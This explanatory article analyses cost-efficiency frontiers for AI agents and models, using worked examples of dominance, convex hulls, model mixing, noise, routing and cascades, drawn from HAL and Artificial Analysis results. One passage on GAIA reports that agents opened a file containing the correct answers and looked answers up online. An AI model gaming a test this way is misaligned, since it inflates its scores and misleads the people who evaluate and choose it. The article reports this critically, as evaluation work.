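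The experiment covers only easy problems that come with example tests, so the simple strategies know when to stop. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether debugging and reflection help on harder work such as SWE-bench. The example tests are also imperfect. Escalation scored below GPT-4 because a cheap model's code sometimes passes the example tests and then fails the full ones. (The group later wrote a paper on how far retrying can go with an imperfect checker, which Princeton University's *SAgE* page lists.)

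When the researchers repeated the experiment with older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the elaborate agents again did no better than the simple strategies. LATS cost $360 and scored 83.5%. Escalation now scored 87.6%, slightly higher than the 86.5% for one attempt by GPT-4, at a seventh of the cost.

### Dominated models

A model is dominated if another is at least as good and at least as cheap, and better on one of the two. In symbols, if model i has cost cᵢ and score sᵢ, then model j dominates it when

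cⱼ ≤ cᵢ and sⱼ ≥ sᵢ, with at least one of the two strict.

The Pareto frontier is the set of all models that are not dominated. Here are six invented models, with the cost per task and the percentage of tasks each one solves:

| Model | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40 |
| B | $0.40 | 50 |
| C | $0.50 | 62 |
| D | $1.00 | 65 |
| F | $1.50 | 60 |
| E | $2.00 | 70 |

C dominates F because it scores 2 points more for a third of the price. Nothing dominates the other five, so they form the Pareto frontier.

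The Pareto frontier is a lenient standard because it always includes the cheapest model, however badly it scores, and the highest-scoring model, however much it costs. A seventh model that scored 70.1 for $200 per task would be on it too.

### Mixing two models

B looks defensible, since the only cheaper model scores 10 points less. But a buyer can also use A and C together. If a share p of the tasks, picked at random, goes to one model and the rest to another, the average cost and the expected score are

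cost = p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂

score = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂

As p goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line between the two models. If 25% of tasks go to A and 75% to C, the cost is 0.25 × $0.10 + 0.75 × $0.50 = $0.40, the same as B's. The score is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 62 = 56.5, which is 6.5 points higher than B's. A different mix of A and C would match B's score of 50 for about $0.28.

The buyer doesn't need to know which tasks are hard, because a random split is enough. (Routing, which sends each question to the model expected to handle it best for the money, can do better still.)

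A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape around all the points on the plot, and its upper-left edge is the efficient frontier. No other model or mix of other models is both cheaper and more accurate than a model at a corner of that edge.

Kapoor and colleagues had already made the mixing argument in AI Snake Oil's *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, giving GPT-4 with one attempt as an example of a strategy the argument rules out. No cheaper strategy in the HumanEval table scores higher than GPT-4's 89.6%, but using escalation on 24% of the problems and warming on the other 76% would score about 91.2% for the same $1.93.

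HAL also adds the origin, a point with zero cost and zero score, because a buyer can choose not to use an agent. Mixing a model with the origin means attempting only some of the tasks. Adding the origin means a model no longer makes the frontier just for being the cheapest, because the first corner after the origin is always the model with the most points per dollar. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the starting point should arguably be a score of 25, because guessing is free.

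### Finding the corners

The corners can be found by hand or with a few lines of code:

1. Sort the models by cost and put the origin first.
2. Delete any model that costs more than the highest-scoring one. It is dominated, and if it came last it would have no neighbour on its right to test it against.
3. Go through the points that have a neighbour on each side. Drop any point that lies on or below the line joining its neighbours.
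4. Repeat step 3 with the remaining points until nothing more drops out.

At cost c₂, the line from (c₁, s₁) to (c₃, s₃) has the height

s₁ + (s₃ − s₁) × (c₂ − c₁) / (c₃ − c₁)

In the example, E has both the highest score and the highest cost, so step 2 deletes nothing. Step 3 then goes as follows:

| Pass | Model | Neighbours | Height of the line | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Origin and B | 12.5 | 40 | Keep |
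| 1 | B | A and C | 56.5 | 50 | Drop |
| 1 | C | A and D | 51.1 | 62 | Keep |
| 1 | D | C and F | 61.0 | 65 | Keep |
| 1 | F | D and E | 67.5 | 60 | Drop |
| 2 | A | Origin and C | 12.4 | 40 | Keep |
| 2 | C | A and D | 51.1 | 62 | Keep |
| 2 | D | C and E | 64.7 | 65 | Keep |

The efficient frontier runs from the origin through A, C, D and E. The second pass is necessary because D was 4 points above the line to F, but is only 0.3 points above the line from C to E once F is removed. If D had scored 64.5, a mix of C and E would have beaten it, so a little noise in the scores could take D off the frontier.

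### What one more solved task costs

The slope between two corners gives the price of improvement. For 100 tasks, one point of score is one more solved task:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra tasks solved | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to A | $10 | 40 | $0.25 |
| A to C | $40 | 22 | $1.82 |
| C to D | $50 | 3 | $16.67 |
| D to E | $100 | 5 | $20.00 |

The price rises at every step, as it must on a convex hull. The best choice is C for a buyer who values a solved task at $5, D at $18, and E above $20.

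Average costs can hide how expensive the last few tasks are. E solves 70 tasks for $200, an average of $2.86 each, but the last five cost $20 each. A buyer who values a solved task at $5 would lose $15 on each of those five, even though the average is below $5.

The hull is also useful to buyers who never mix models. Suppose each solved task is worth V dollars. Over 100 tasks, B solves 10 more than A for an extra $30, so it is better than A only if V is above $3. C solves 12 more than B for an extra $10, so B is better than C only if V is below $0.83. No value of V satisfies both conditions, so B is never the best choice. The same is true of every model below the hull, if each solved task is worth the same and failures cost nothing extra.

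These prices are meaningful because the score counts solved tasks. A slope means much less when the score is in arbitrary units, so *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* treats measures of real-world quantities, such as an agent's profits, as more trustworthy.

Some comparisons don't need a cost axis. METR (2026) suggests that the raw score is fine when, given a reasonable budget, extra spending hardly changes it. When the score keeps rising with spending, a useful measure has to account for cost.

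### The logarithmic-axis error

Models' costs can differ by a factor of 100 or more, so many charts use a logarithmic cost axis, on which the distance from $0.10 to $1 is the same as from $1 to $10. Each model's position is still correct, but a straight line between two models no longer shows what a mix of them would achieve.

On a logarithmic axis, $0.40 is ln(0.40/0.10) / ln(0.50/0.10) ≈ 86% of the way from A to C, so a straight line between them passes $0.40 at a score of 40 + 0.861 × 22 ≈ 58.9. A real mix scores only 56.5 at that price. A model that scored 58 for $0.40 would beat every mix and belong on the hull, but a hull drawn on the logarithmic chart would wrongly exclude it because it would fall below the line.

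The same mistake would remove D. On the logarithmic chart, a straight line from C to E reaches 66 at $1.00, above D's 65, but a real mix of C and E at that price scores 64.7. The straight line overstates a mix's score whenever the more expensive model scores higher, because the real mixes form a curve below the line.

At the cheap end, the error goes the other way. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the chart can't include the origin. A model that solved 5% of tasks for $0.05 would be the leftmost point and would stay on the hull, even though a buyer could solve 20% for the same money by attempting half the tasks with A.

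The remedy is to calculate the hull in dollars before plotting it, and to draw its segments as curves if the cost axis is logarithmic. HAL's published charts use linear cost axes that start at zero, so their straight lines are correct.

### When a mix is no substitute

The mixing argument is about averages, and some buyers don't care about an average.

The Pareto frontier is the better guide for someone with a single task, because they can't split it between A and C. If the limit for that task is $0.40, C is too expensive, and B's 50% chance of success is better than A's 40%. If the task must succeed whatever it costs, E is the best choice, and any mix would lower the chance of success.

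A minimum quality level can have the same effect. Suppose a company requires any model that deals with its customers to solve at least 45% of their problems. That rules out A, alone or in a mix, so B becomes the cheapest acceptable model. If the company applies the minimum only to its average over all customers, a mix of A and C is still acceptable. The Princeton group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends minimum levels for agents that work without supervision, on the grounds that 90% success with unpredictable failures isn't good enough for them. A person who reviews a coding assistant's work can tolerate more failures.

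Random mixing also makes results less consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that average accuracy hides whether an agent does the same thing each time. Their tracker measures the consistency of outcomes on a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of runs that succeed. If C always solves a certain task and A never does, each has a perfect consistency of 1. A mix that sends the task to C 75% of the time has a consistency of (2 × 0.75 − 1)² = 0.25. A company can avoid this by always sending the same customer or type of task to the same model, as long as it doesn't accidentally give one model all the hard tasks.

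The argument fails for Elo ratings for a different reason, which is that they aren't averages over tasks. Suppose a buyer splits tasks evenly between models rated 1400 and 1800. Against an opponent rated 1800, the two models win about 9% and 50% of comparisons, so the mix wins 29.5%, which corresponds to a rating of 1649. Against an opponent rated 1400, its rating would be 1551. The mix therefore has no fixed position on the plot, and placing it at 1600, the midpoint of a straight line between the two models, is only an approximation.

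The approximation is good enough for the Artificial Analysis index, where an error of 49 Elo points on AA-Briefcase changes the total by only about 0.4 points. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs more care, because it isn't an average of scores.

A mix can also cost more than the formula implies, because the buyer has to set up both models. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of setting up an agent from the variable cost of running it. On HotPotQA, a test of questions that require several documents, they tuned an agent's prompts for cost as well as accuracy. This cut the running cost for GPT-3.5 by 53% with similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of tuning after roughly 1,300 tasks. Mixing two models is likewise worth it only if the buyer has enough tasks to spread the setup cost over.

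### The 2025 study

HAL grew out of the HumanEval experiment. As an example of the problem, *About HAL* describes an agent that is 1% more accurate than another and ten times as expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), first circulated in October 2025. They collected 21,730 rollouts (attempts by an agent at a task) for about $40,000.

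The models included Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Their developers have since released several newer generations, so the results are too old to guide a choice of model today.

The costliest model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average less than a third of the models were on it. (HAL calls its hull a Pareto frontier, so its "Pareto optimal" label means that an agent is at a corner of the hull.)

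These figures are close to what chance would produce if cost and score were unrelated. The study compared roughly a dozen agent settings on each benchmark. The most expensive of 12 is on the frontier only if it also has the best score, which would happen by chance in one benchmark out of 12, or 0.75 times in nine on average. About 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12 ≈ 3.1 of the 12 would be undominated, and some of those would still lie below the hull. Paying more was therefore at best a weak way to get a better result.

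Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven of nine benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort with four each. DeepSeek R1 was never on it. Flash appeared so often mostly because of its low price, $0.10 per million input tokens compared with $15 for Opus 4.1. On the leaderboard's science benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, Flash solved only 11% of the tasks in its better run, so a model on the frontier can still be useless to a buyer who needs most tasks done.

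A change of a few points can decide whether a model is on the frontier. In the final paper, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30% on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much, so it dominated GPT-5. In the preprint by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), o4-mini scored 27%, and at that score it would not have dominated GPT-5.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, more effort didn't improve accuracy. The abstract's phrase "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates this, because the 21 cases include ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect at least half of the 36 comparisons to show no improvement, so the result is more consistent with effort having no effect than with it doing harm.

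The finding probably doesn't apply to current models. The study's high setting allowed Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, gains 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index between low and maximum effort.

### Tokens or dollars

The choice of cost measure also changes the frontier. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars, because each token was expensive.

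Dollar costs show what a buyer pays, but they become outdated when prices change. OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% since its release. In the invented example, the same cut would lower F's cost from $1.50 to $0.30. F, previously dominated, would become a corner of the hull and would dominate B, although neither model had changed. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore recommends publishing token counts along with costs so that readers can recalculate with current prices. HAL's website lets them do this.

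Developers can choose flattering cost measures as well as flattering benchmarks. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B in 2024, it plotted performance against active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. On that chart, the older Mixtral 8x7B seemed to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company charged twice as much for the Mixtral model. Kapoor and colleagues presume that Mistral chose this measure because it made its models look better.

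Even an accurate dollar figure may not match a buyer's costs. The NovelQA benchmark tests models on questions about whole novels, giving them all the questions about a novel at once. A system that looks up relevant passages then costs half as much as one that reads the entire book. Real users tend to ask one question at a time, so the second system has to process the book again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that, used this way, it cost more than 20 times as much as the lookup system, with about the same accuracy.

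### Newer results on the leaderboard

Princeton University's *HAL* page now shows 26,597 rollouts, but the team has paused adding new models so it can focus on reliability. The most recent models on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page date from November 2025. In this benchmark, an agent tries to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code.

The page lists 49 results, each with the cost of running the whole benchmark. Eight combinations of cost and accuracy are undominated, meaning that no other result is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Only three of these eight are corners of the hull.

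| Agent | Cost | Accuracy | Hull at that cost | Corner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B High, general harness | $2.05 | 8.9% | 8.9% | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.21 | 11.1% | 11.2% | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $12.55 | 20.0% | 20.0% | Yes |
| GPT-5 Medium | $31.76 | 26.7% | 34.9% | No |
| o4-mini High | $45.37 | 35.6% | 45.4% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | $65.58 | 46.7% | 61.1% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | $68.33 | 62.2% | 63.2% | No |
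| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | $87.16 | 77.8% | 77.8% | Yes |

HAL marks the same three agents as Pareto optimal. Its page for the *Claude Code* harness lists Sonnet 4.5 as off the frontier, although no agent dominates it. Sending 75% of the tasks to Opus 4.5 and the rest to DeepSeek V3.1 would cost the same as Sonnet 4.5 and score one point more. The scores are consistent with a test of 45 tasks, so one point is less than half a task, and a buyer who prefers a single model can reasonably ignore the difference. Sonnet 4 is 14 points below the hull, which is a much stronger reason not to choose it.

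HAL's cost figures are approximate. The figures leave out the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed, which probably makes some agents look more expensive than they are. Costs also vary between runs. Two runs of DeepSeek R1 in the same harness cost about $35 and $128.

In the 2025 study, CORE-Bench Hard was the only benchmark where Opus 4.1 at its ordinary setting was on the dollar frontier, scoring 51.1% for $412. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code now dominates it at about a fifth of the cost. The harness is part of the reason. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 note from the HAL team, reports that Opus 4.5 scored only 42% in the team's own harness and cost $153 or more there. But Opus 4.1 did better in the team's harness than in Claude Code.

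The team now doubts its earlier assumption that running all models in one harness allows a fair comparison, because developers may train their models to work with their own harnesses.

The team also checked Opus 4.5's failed answers by hand and found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected several. The correction raised its score to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Using this figure in the table would be unfair unless the other agents got the same check, because it would raise the hull and make every other agent look worse.

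HAL's front page lists the three most accurate agents on each of its nine benchmarks, 27 in total. Thirteen of them are dominated by another agent in the same top three. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, o3 and o4-mini both scored 9.2%, but o3 cost $111 and o4-mini, with a simpler harness, cost $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, Claude Sonnet 4 cost nine times as much as GPT-5 and scored two points lower, also with a different harness. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, is the only benchmark where none of the top three is dominated. On USACO, going from o4-mini at low effort to o4-mini at high effort costs about $4.50 per extra point, and going from there to GPT-5 costs about $9 per extra point.

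The results on GAIA, which tests agents on questions that often need web research, call for more caution. An older copy of the *GAIA Benchmark* page marks Claude Opus 4 as Pareto optimal, with 64.9% accuracy for $666. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now leads with 74.5% for $178. The top three GAIA results on the front page all come from the same harness. While working on reliability, the Princeton group found that agents in this harness could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had looked up answers online. The group has closed these loopholes for its reliability tests, but unless it has also rerun the three front-page results, their accuracy may be too high.

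## How noise and model routing move the frontier

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed HAL's hull on CORE-Bench Hard by less than half a task, so slightly better luck would have put it on the frontier. Noise like this pushes the whole frontier up instead of averaging out, because models get onto it partly by luck. The hull can also be too low, because it assumes that a buyer can only mix single models at random, and a buyer who sends each question to a suitable model may do better.

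### Lucky models

Suppose ten models cost the same, and each has a true score of 60 and a standard error of 2. The top model should score about 63 by luck, roughly 1.5 standard errors too high, as with the best of ten equal variants on LMArena. The frontier then passes through 63, though none of the ten models would be expected to score that high again. With 50 such models, the top score would be about 64.5, so a frontier can rise just because a leaderboard has more entries.

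Costs are noisy too. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) ran 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, twice on the same 294 questions with identical settings. Between the two runs, 5.37% of the results flipped between right and wrong, and the total cost fell by 3.8%. A model that happens to use few tokens in a run looks efficient, so luck moves the frontier towards lower costs as well as higher scores.

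### How the Capability Frontier is built

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tried to correct for both errors. They ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops model routers and so benefits if routing looks valuable. The models date from 2025 (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are among the strongest).

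Their frontier describes a perfect router, one that knows each model's chance of success and average cost on each question. For every question, it picks the model with the highest value of

α × quality − (1 − α) × cost

with quality and cost both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At α = 1 only quality counts, and at lower values the router accepts weaker models to save money. Averaging quality and cost over all questions gives one point, and varying α traces the curve. The points lie on a convex hull, for the same reason that a buyer with a fixed value per solved task always ends up at a corner.

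The researchers had to estimate the true chances of success from ten runs. Picking the best of many noisy estimates distorts the result far more here than in a ranking of whole models. If all 21 models answer a question correctly half the time, the best-looking model will on average have got about 7.9 of its ten runs right, assuming the runs are independent. A naive calculation therefore puts the router's accuracy on that question at 79% when it is really 50%.

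To correct this, Fowler and colleagues calculated the naive result for different numbers of runs, found that it fell as the number of runs increased, and extrapolated to infinitely many runs. They admit that extrapolating from only ten runs is risky, and they checked the method on simulated data and against a second statistical model.

The correction to accuracy was small, from an average of 89.4% to 88.8%, because most models are consistently right or wrong on most questions. On BigCodeBench, a coding test, the accuracy correction was 4.5 points. The correction to cost was much larger. The naive router appeared to cost 5.4 cents per question, and the corrected one 8.3 cents.

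### What the 54% and the 82% measure

| Method | Average accuracy | Average cost per question | Average cut in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | $0.17 | — |
| Perfect router | 88.8% | $0.08 | 54% |
| One run of all 21 models, perfect judge | 91.7% | $0.93 | 66% |
| Ten runs of all 21 models, perfect judge | 95.2% | $9.34 | 82% |

The 54% gain comes from using several models instead of one. According to the abstract, the comparison is at matched cost. That description is fair, or even an understatement, because the perfect router costs less than the best single model on 15 of the 16 benchmarks. The router can also match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

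But the 54% figure makes the improvement look larger than it is, because it averages the percentage cuts in errors on the separate benchmarks, and these are largest where hardly any errors remain. On the C++ version of HumanEval, accuracy rises from 95.1% to 99.3%, which is an 86% cut in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, accuracy rises about twice as many points, from 40.8% to 49.0%, but errors fall by only 14%. Five of the 16 benchmarks are versions of HumanEval in different programming languages. If you average the accuracies first, the error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%.

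Reaching the 82% in the paper's title requires ten answers from each of the 21 models, 210 in all, and a free judge that always recognises a correct answer. The abstract's "matched cost" doesn't apply to this figure, because the answers alone cost about 55 times as much as the best single model's.

A perfect judge also counts lucky guesses as ability. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, at least one of 21 independent random guessers would be correct 99.8% of the time. The 100% reached by the study's 21 models, with one run each, is therefore very weak evidence of what they know, and the title's claim that benchmarks miss 82% of performance is badly misleading. The perfect router's 6.4 points are the figure worth testing.

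### Can a router predict who will be right?

Suppose a benchmark has 50 coding questions and 50 legal ones. Model X solves 35 coding questions and 25 legal ones, while model Y solves 25 coding questions and 35 legal ones. Each model scores 60, and so does a random mix of the two, on average. A router that sends coding questions to X and legal questions to Y scores 70. If the models' errors are independent within each subject, choosing the correct model in hindsight for every question would score 85. A router that has to choose in advance can gain some of those extra 15 points only if something in the question indicates which model will fail on it.

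Some of a perfect router's advantage may be luck. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) tested five copies of one small vision-language model, trained with different random seeds. A perfect router seemed to gain 0.113 on the paper's reliability measure, but chance reproduced 0.096 of that. *VidRouteBench* (2026), which studied routing between video-generation settings, reports that 47% of the apparent gain remained when the researchers picked the best setting on one run and scored it on another.

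Luck matters less when a router chooses between language models that really differ. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best setups trailed a perfect router by 10.6 to 29.4 points. When the researchers replaced single answers with the majority result of ten on one benchmark, 93% of the gap remained.

The gap there is mostly real, but the routers couldn't close it. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and one of the simplest, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did well on them, was among the top two on average accuracy. Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. Using thirteen times as much training data and larger, better-tuned text encoders added only 1.24 points.

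Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, measured how much of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router a working router recovers. With eight small open models, that gap was 9.7 to 30.7 points, depending on the benchmark. The best router that saw only the question gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. After correcting for having picked the best of eleven policies, they couldn't rule out a gain of zero.

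Results with stronger models are mixed. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers over 13 leading models of 2025. The best raised average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter's commercial router, which chose from its own pool of models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5. These figures come from the settings that gave each router its best results, so they probably overstate performance a little.

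A learned router may not be necessary. Lee wrote a fixed table that assigns one model to each combination of task type and language. With this table, the models answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. A perfect router would have reached 274. Lee chose and scored the table on the same questions, with only 14 per combination, so some of the 17 extra correct answers are surely luck. The 57% saving is easier to believe because the cost varied by only 3.8% between runs.

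A frontier drawn from single models is therefore too low, but this matters much less in practice than the results for a perfect router suggest. Most of the working routers here gained at most a few points, about as much as luck added to the top score among ten equally good models.

### What checking costs

A cascade doesn't have to predict anything. Like the escalation strategy on HumanEval, it turns to an expensive model only when the cheap one's answer fails a check. If a share r of the questions goes on, the average cost is

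cost of cheap model + cost of check + r × cost of expensive model

The right comparison for a cascade is with the hull, not with the expensive model. In the invented HAL example, C costs $0.50 per task, D costs $1.00 and scores 65, and E costs $2.00 and scores 70. A cascade that runs C first, then uses a $0.10 check to send 30% of the tasks to E, costs $0.50 + $0.10 + 0.3 × $2.00 = $1.20 per task. That is 40% cheaper than E, but a random mix of D and E, which lies on the hull, scores 66 at the same price, so the cascade is worth building only if it scores above 66.

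*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight mostly older models. Most versions used the cheap model's token probabilities to check its answers at no extra cost. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, but adding a third model almost never helped.

Much of that gain would have come from mixing alone. When Bouchard compared cascades with passing on the same share of questions at random, the cascades' average advantage ranged from almost nothing to 3.2 points. Even this probably overstates the gain over a hull, because random escalation still pays for the cheap model on every question, and a random mix doesn't. The advantage is limited because a low confidence score often marks a question that the expensive model will also get wrong, so passing it on doesn't help.

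Cascades do best when the work is mostly easy. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) tested a cascade on 1,319 school-level maths problems. GPT-6 Luna answered each problem and rated its answer in a separate call, and doubtful answers were sent to GPT-6.1 Sol. The cascade got 97.95% right, while Sol alone got 97.88% at 2.19 times the cascade's cost. Leaving out the cost of the rating calls would have raised that ratio to 2.70. On 2,500 fresh questions, the paper's learned router scored 96.28%, and a random mix of models at the same cost scored 96.32%.

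Using an unreliable checker is worse than using none. In another test with small Qwen models, 81% of the answers that an AI checker accepted with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A simple program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27% of them, but all of those were correct.

The choice of baseline can hide poor value for money. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a cascade that checks whether documents support a claim and sends 29.9% of claims to an expensive model. The cascade cost 61 times as much as its cheap tier alone and scored 0.83 points higher on accuracy. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −3.36 to 4.86, so the cascade may not be more accurate. It may have let through fewer unsupported claims, but the evidence for that was borderline.

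### Resampling the hull

Since noise can matter as much as routing, a frontier needs error bars for both score and cost. If you have the results for each task, resampling gives you both:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every model's score and cost on the tasks drawn, using the same tasks for all models.
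3. Find the corners of the hull again.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and count how often each model is a corner.

If there are several runs per task, the result leaves out most of the run-to-run variation that Lee measured unless the sampling also draws among the runs.

HAL's results for CORE-Bench Hard show why the count is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Four undominated agents lie below the line from DeepSeek V3.1 to Claude Opus 4.5. The last column gives the estimated share of resampled datasets in which each agent would land above that line. The estimates assume 45 tasks, a correlation of 0.5 between agents' results, and fixed costs.

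| Agent | Points below the line | Share of resamples above it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 1.0 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Medium | 8.2 | 8% |
| o4-mini High | 9.8 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 14.4 | 1% |

HAL marks all four as off the frontier. That is a safe conclusion for Sonnet 4, but the odds are close to even for Sonnet 4.5. A buyer should treat Sonnet 4.5 as a candidate and decide on other grounds, such as speed or performance on the buyer's own tasks. The same goes for any model whose interval overlaps the frontier. The interval is best calculated for the model's distance from the frontier, so that luck shared by the models cancels out.

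Step 3 finds the hull again for each resample because, as Shihab and colleagues point out, resampling with the chosen model held fixed doesn't account for the choice. Even then, the count isn't the probability that a model truly belongs on the frontier, because a model whose score was inflated by luck in the original data will also have an inflated score in most of the resamples.

Scoring the corners on fresh data removes that luck. For example, an evaluator can find the corners on one half of the tasks and report their scores on the other half.

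## Reading the cost frontier of November 2026

Artificial Analysis plots models' Intelligence Index scores against their cost per task. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and Artificial Analysis updated the chart the same day. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score. OpenAI's models made up most of the Pareto frontier, and Anthropic's and Meta's made up the rest. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as September's GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of its cost per task.

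Sol's token prices are 20% of GPT-6 Astra's, so a buyer who estimated their relative cost from price lists would have been slightly off. The error is often much larger in other comparisons.

### From token price to cost per task

Developers charge different prices for fresh input, for cached input (text the model has already processed, such as the earlier steps of a long job) and for output. The cost of a run is

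cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Some developers also charge extra for storing text in the cache. Artificial Analysis works out this cost for each test, divides it by the number of tasks, and weights the result by the test's share of the index.

These are the prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
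| GPT-5.6 Sol (September 2026) | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 |

Fable 5.2 costs the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 for input and $40 for output (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

The middle column can greatly affect the total cost. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra processed 1.68 billion input tokens and generated 54.3 million output tokens to run the whole index at maximum effort. If 90% of the input came from the cache, the run would cost $5,907: $1,680 for fresh input, $1,512 for cached input and $2,715 for output. Without caching, it would cost $19,515.

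At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the same tokens with the same caching would cost $4,121. That is 30% less, although the prices most people quote fell by only 20%.

A model can also cost more per task than its predecessor despite a price cut. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and kept other prices the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that the cut saved about $1.40 per task, which implies roughly 1.9 million cached tokens per task. Fable 5.1 still cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort, 20% more than Fable 5, because it generated about 1.7 times as much output.

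The dollar figure is an average over very different jobs, from long business projects to short factual questions, so it is not a reliable estimate of what a typical question costs. It also depends on the version of the index. Fable 5.1 at maximum effort went from $3.76 per task in early September to $12.99 on version 5, with the same token prices, presumably because the new tests take much more work.

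### GPT-6 Astra's price rise

OpenAI priced every type of token for GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the GPT-5.6 Sol price. Astra therefore costs the same per task as Sol if it uses 1/2.5 = 40% as many tokens of each type.

On coding, Astra's lower token use offset its higher price per token. Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, and Astra used a third of Sol's tokens. At 2.5 times the price per token, that would make Astra about 17% cheaper (2.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.83). The measured costs were about level, so Astra's mix of tokens must have shifted somewhat towards the expensive types, or "a third" understates its token use. Astra also scored 2 points higher, so it was the better buy for coding.

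On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra produced only about 10% fewer output tokens and cost 75% more per task, for practically the same score. Token prices had risen to 2.5 times their previous level, so if every type of token had fallen by 10%, the cost would have risen by 125%. The smaller increase means that Astra's token use, weighted by price, fell by about 30% (1.75/2.5 = 0.70). Most of that saving must have come from using fewer input tokens or reading more of them from the cache.

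"With Astra," OpenAI wrote in its launch material, the company "occupies the majority of the cost-efficiency frontier" on tests including this index. Artificial Analysis found the same day that Astra was largely behind its predecessor on the cost chart. Both can be true because the predecessor is also an OpenAI model. OpenAI's claim covers all the company's models on the frontier, but a reader could easily take it as praise for Astra alone.

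A few days later, the tests changed with version 4.3 of the index, and Artificial Analysis showed all five of Astra's effort settings on the frontier. By the end of October, none remained there, because OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Sol had beaten four and Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten the fifth.

### Twelve undominated settings, nine corners

Artificial Analysis published most of the costs behind its 17 November chart only as points in an image, which can't be read precisely enough to calculate a hull. The next best dataset is its *LLM Leaderboard* of 30 October, which lists scores and costs for about 80 combinations of model and effort setting but predates GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2.

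Twelve of these combinations are undominated. The hull calculation is the one used for HAL, in dollars and starting from the origin. The last column gives the extra cost, over 100 tasks, of each index point gained since the previous corner.

| Model and effort | Cost per task | Score | Hull at that cost | Corner? | Price of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, low | $0.01 | 10 | 10 | Yes | $0.10 |
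| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | $0.04 | 19 | 19.5 | No | — |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, low | $0.07 | 29 | 29 | Yes | $0.32 |
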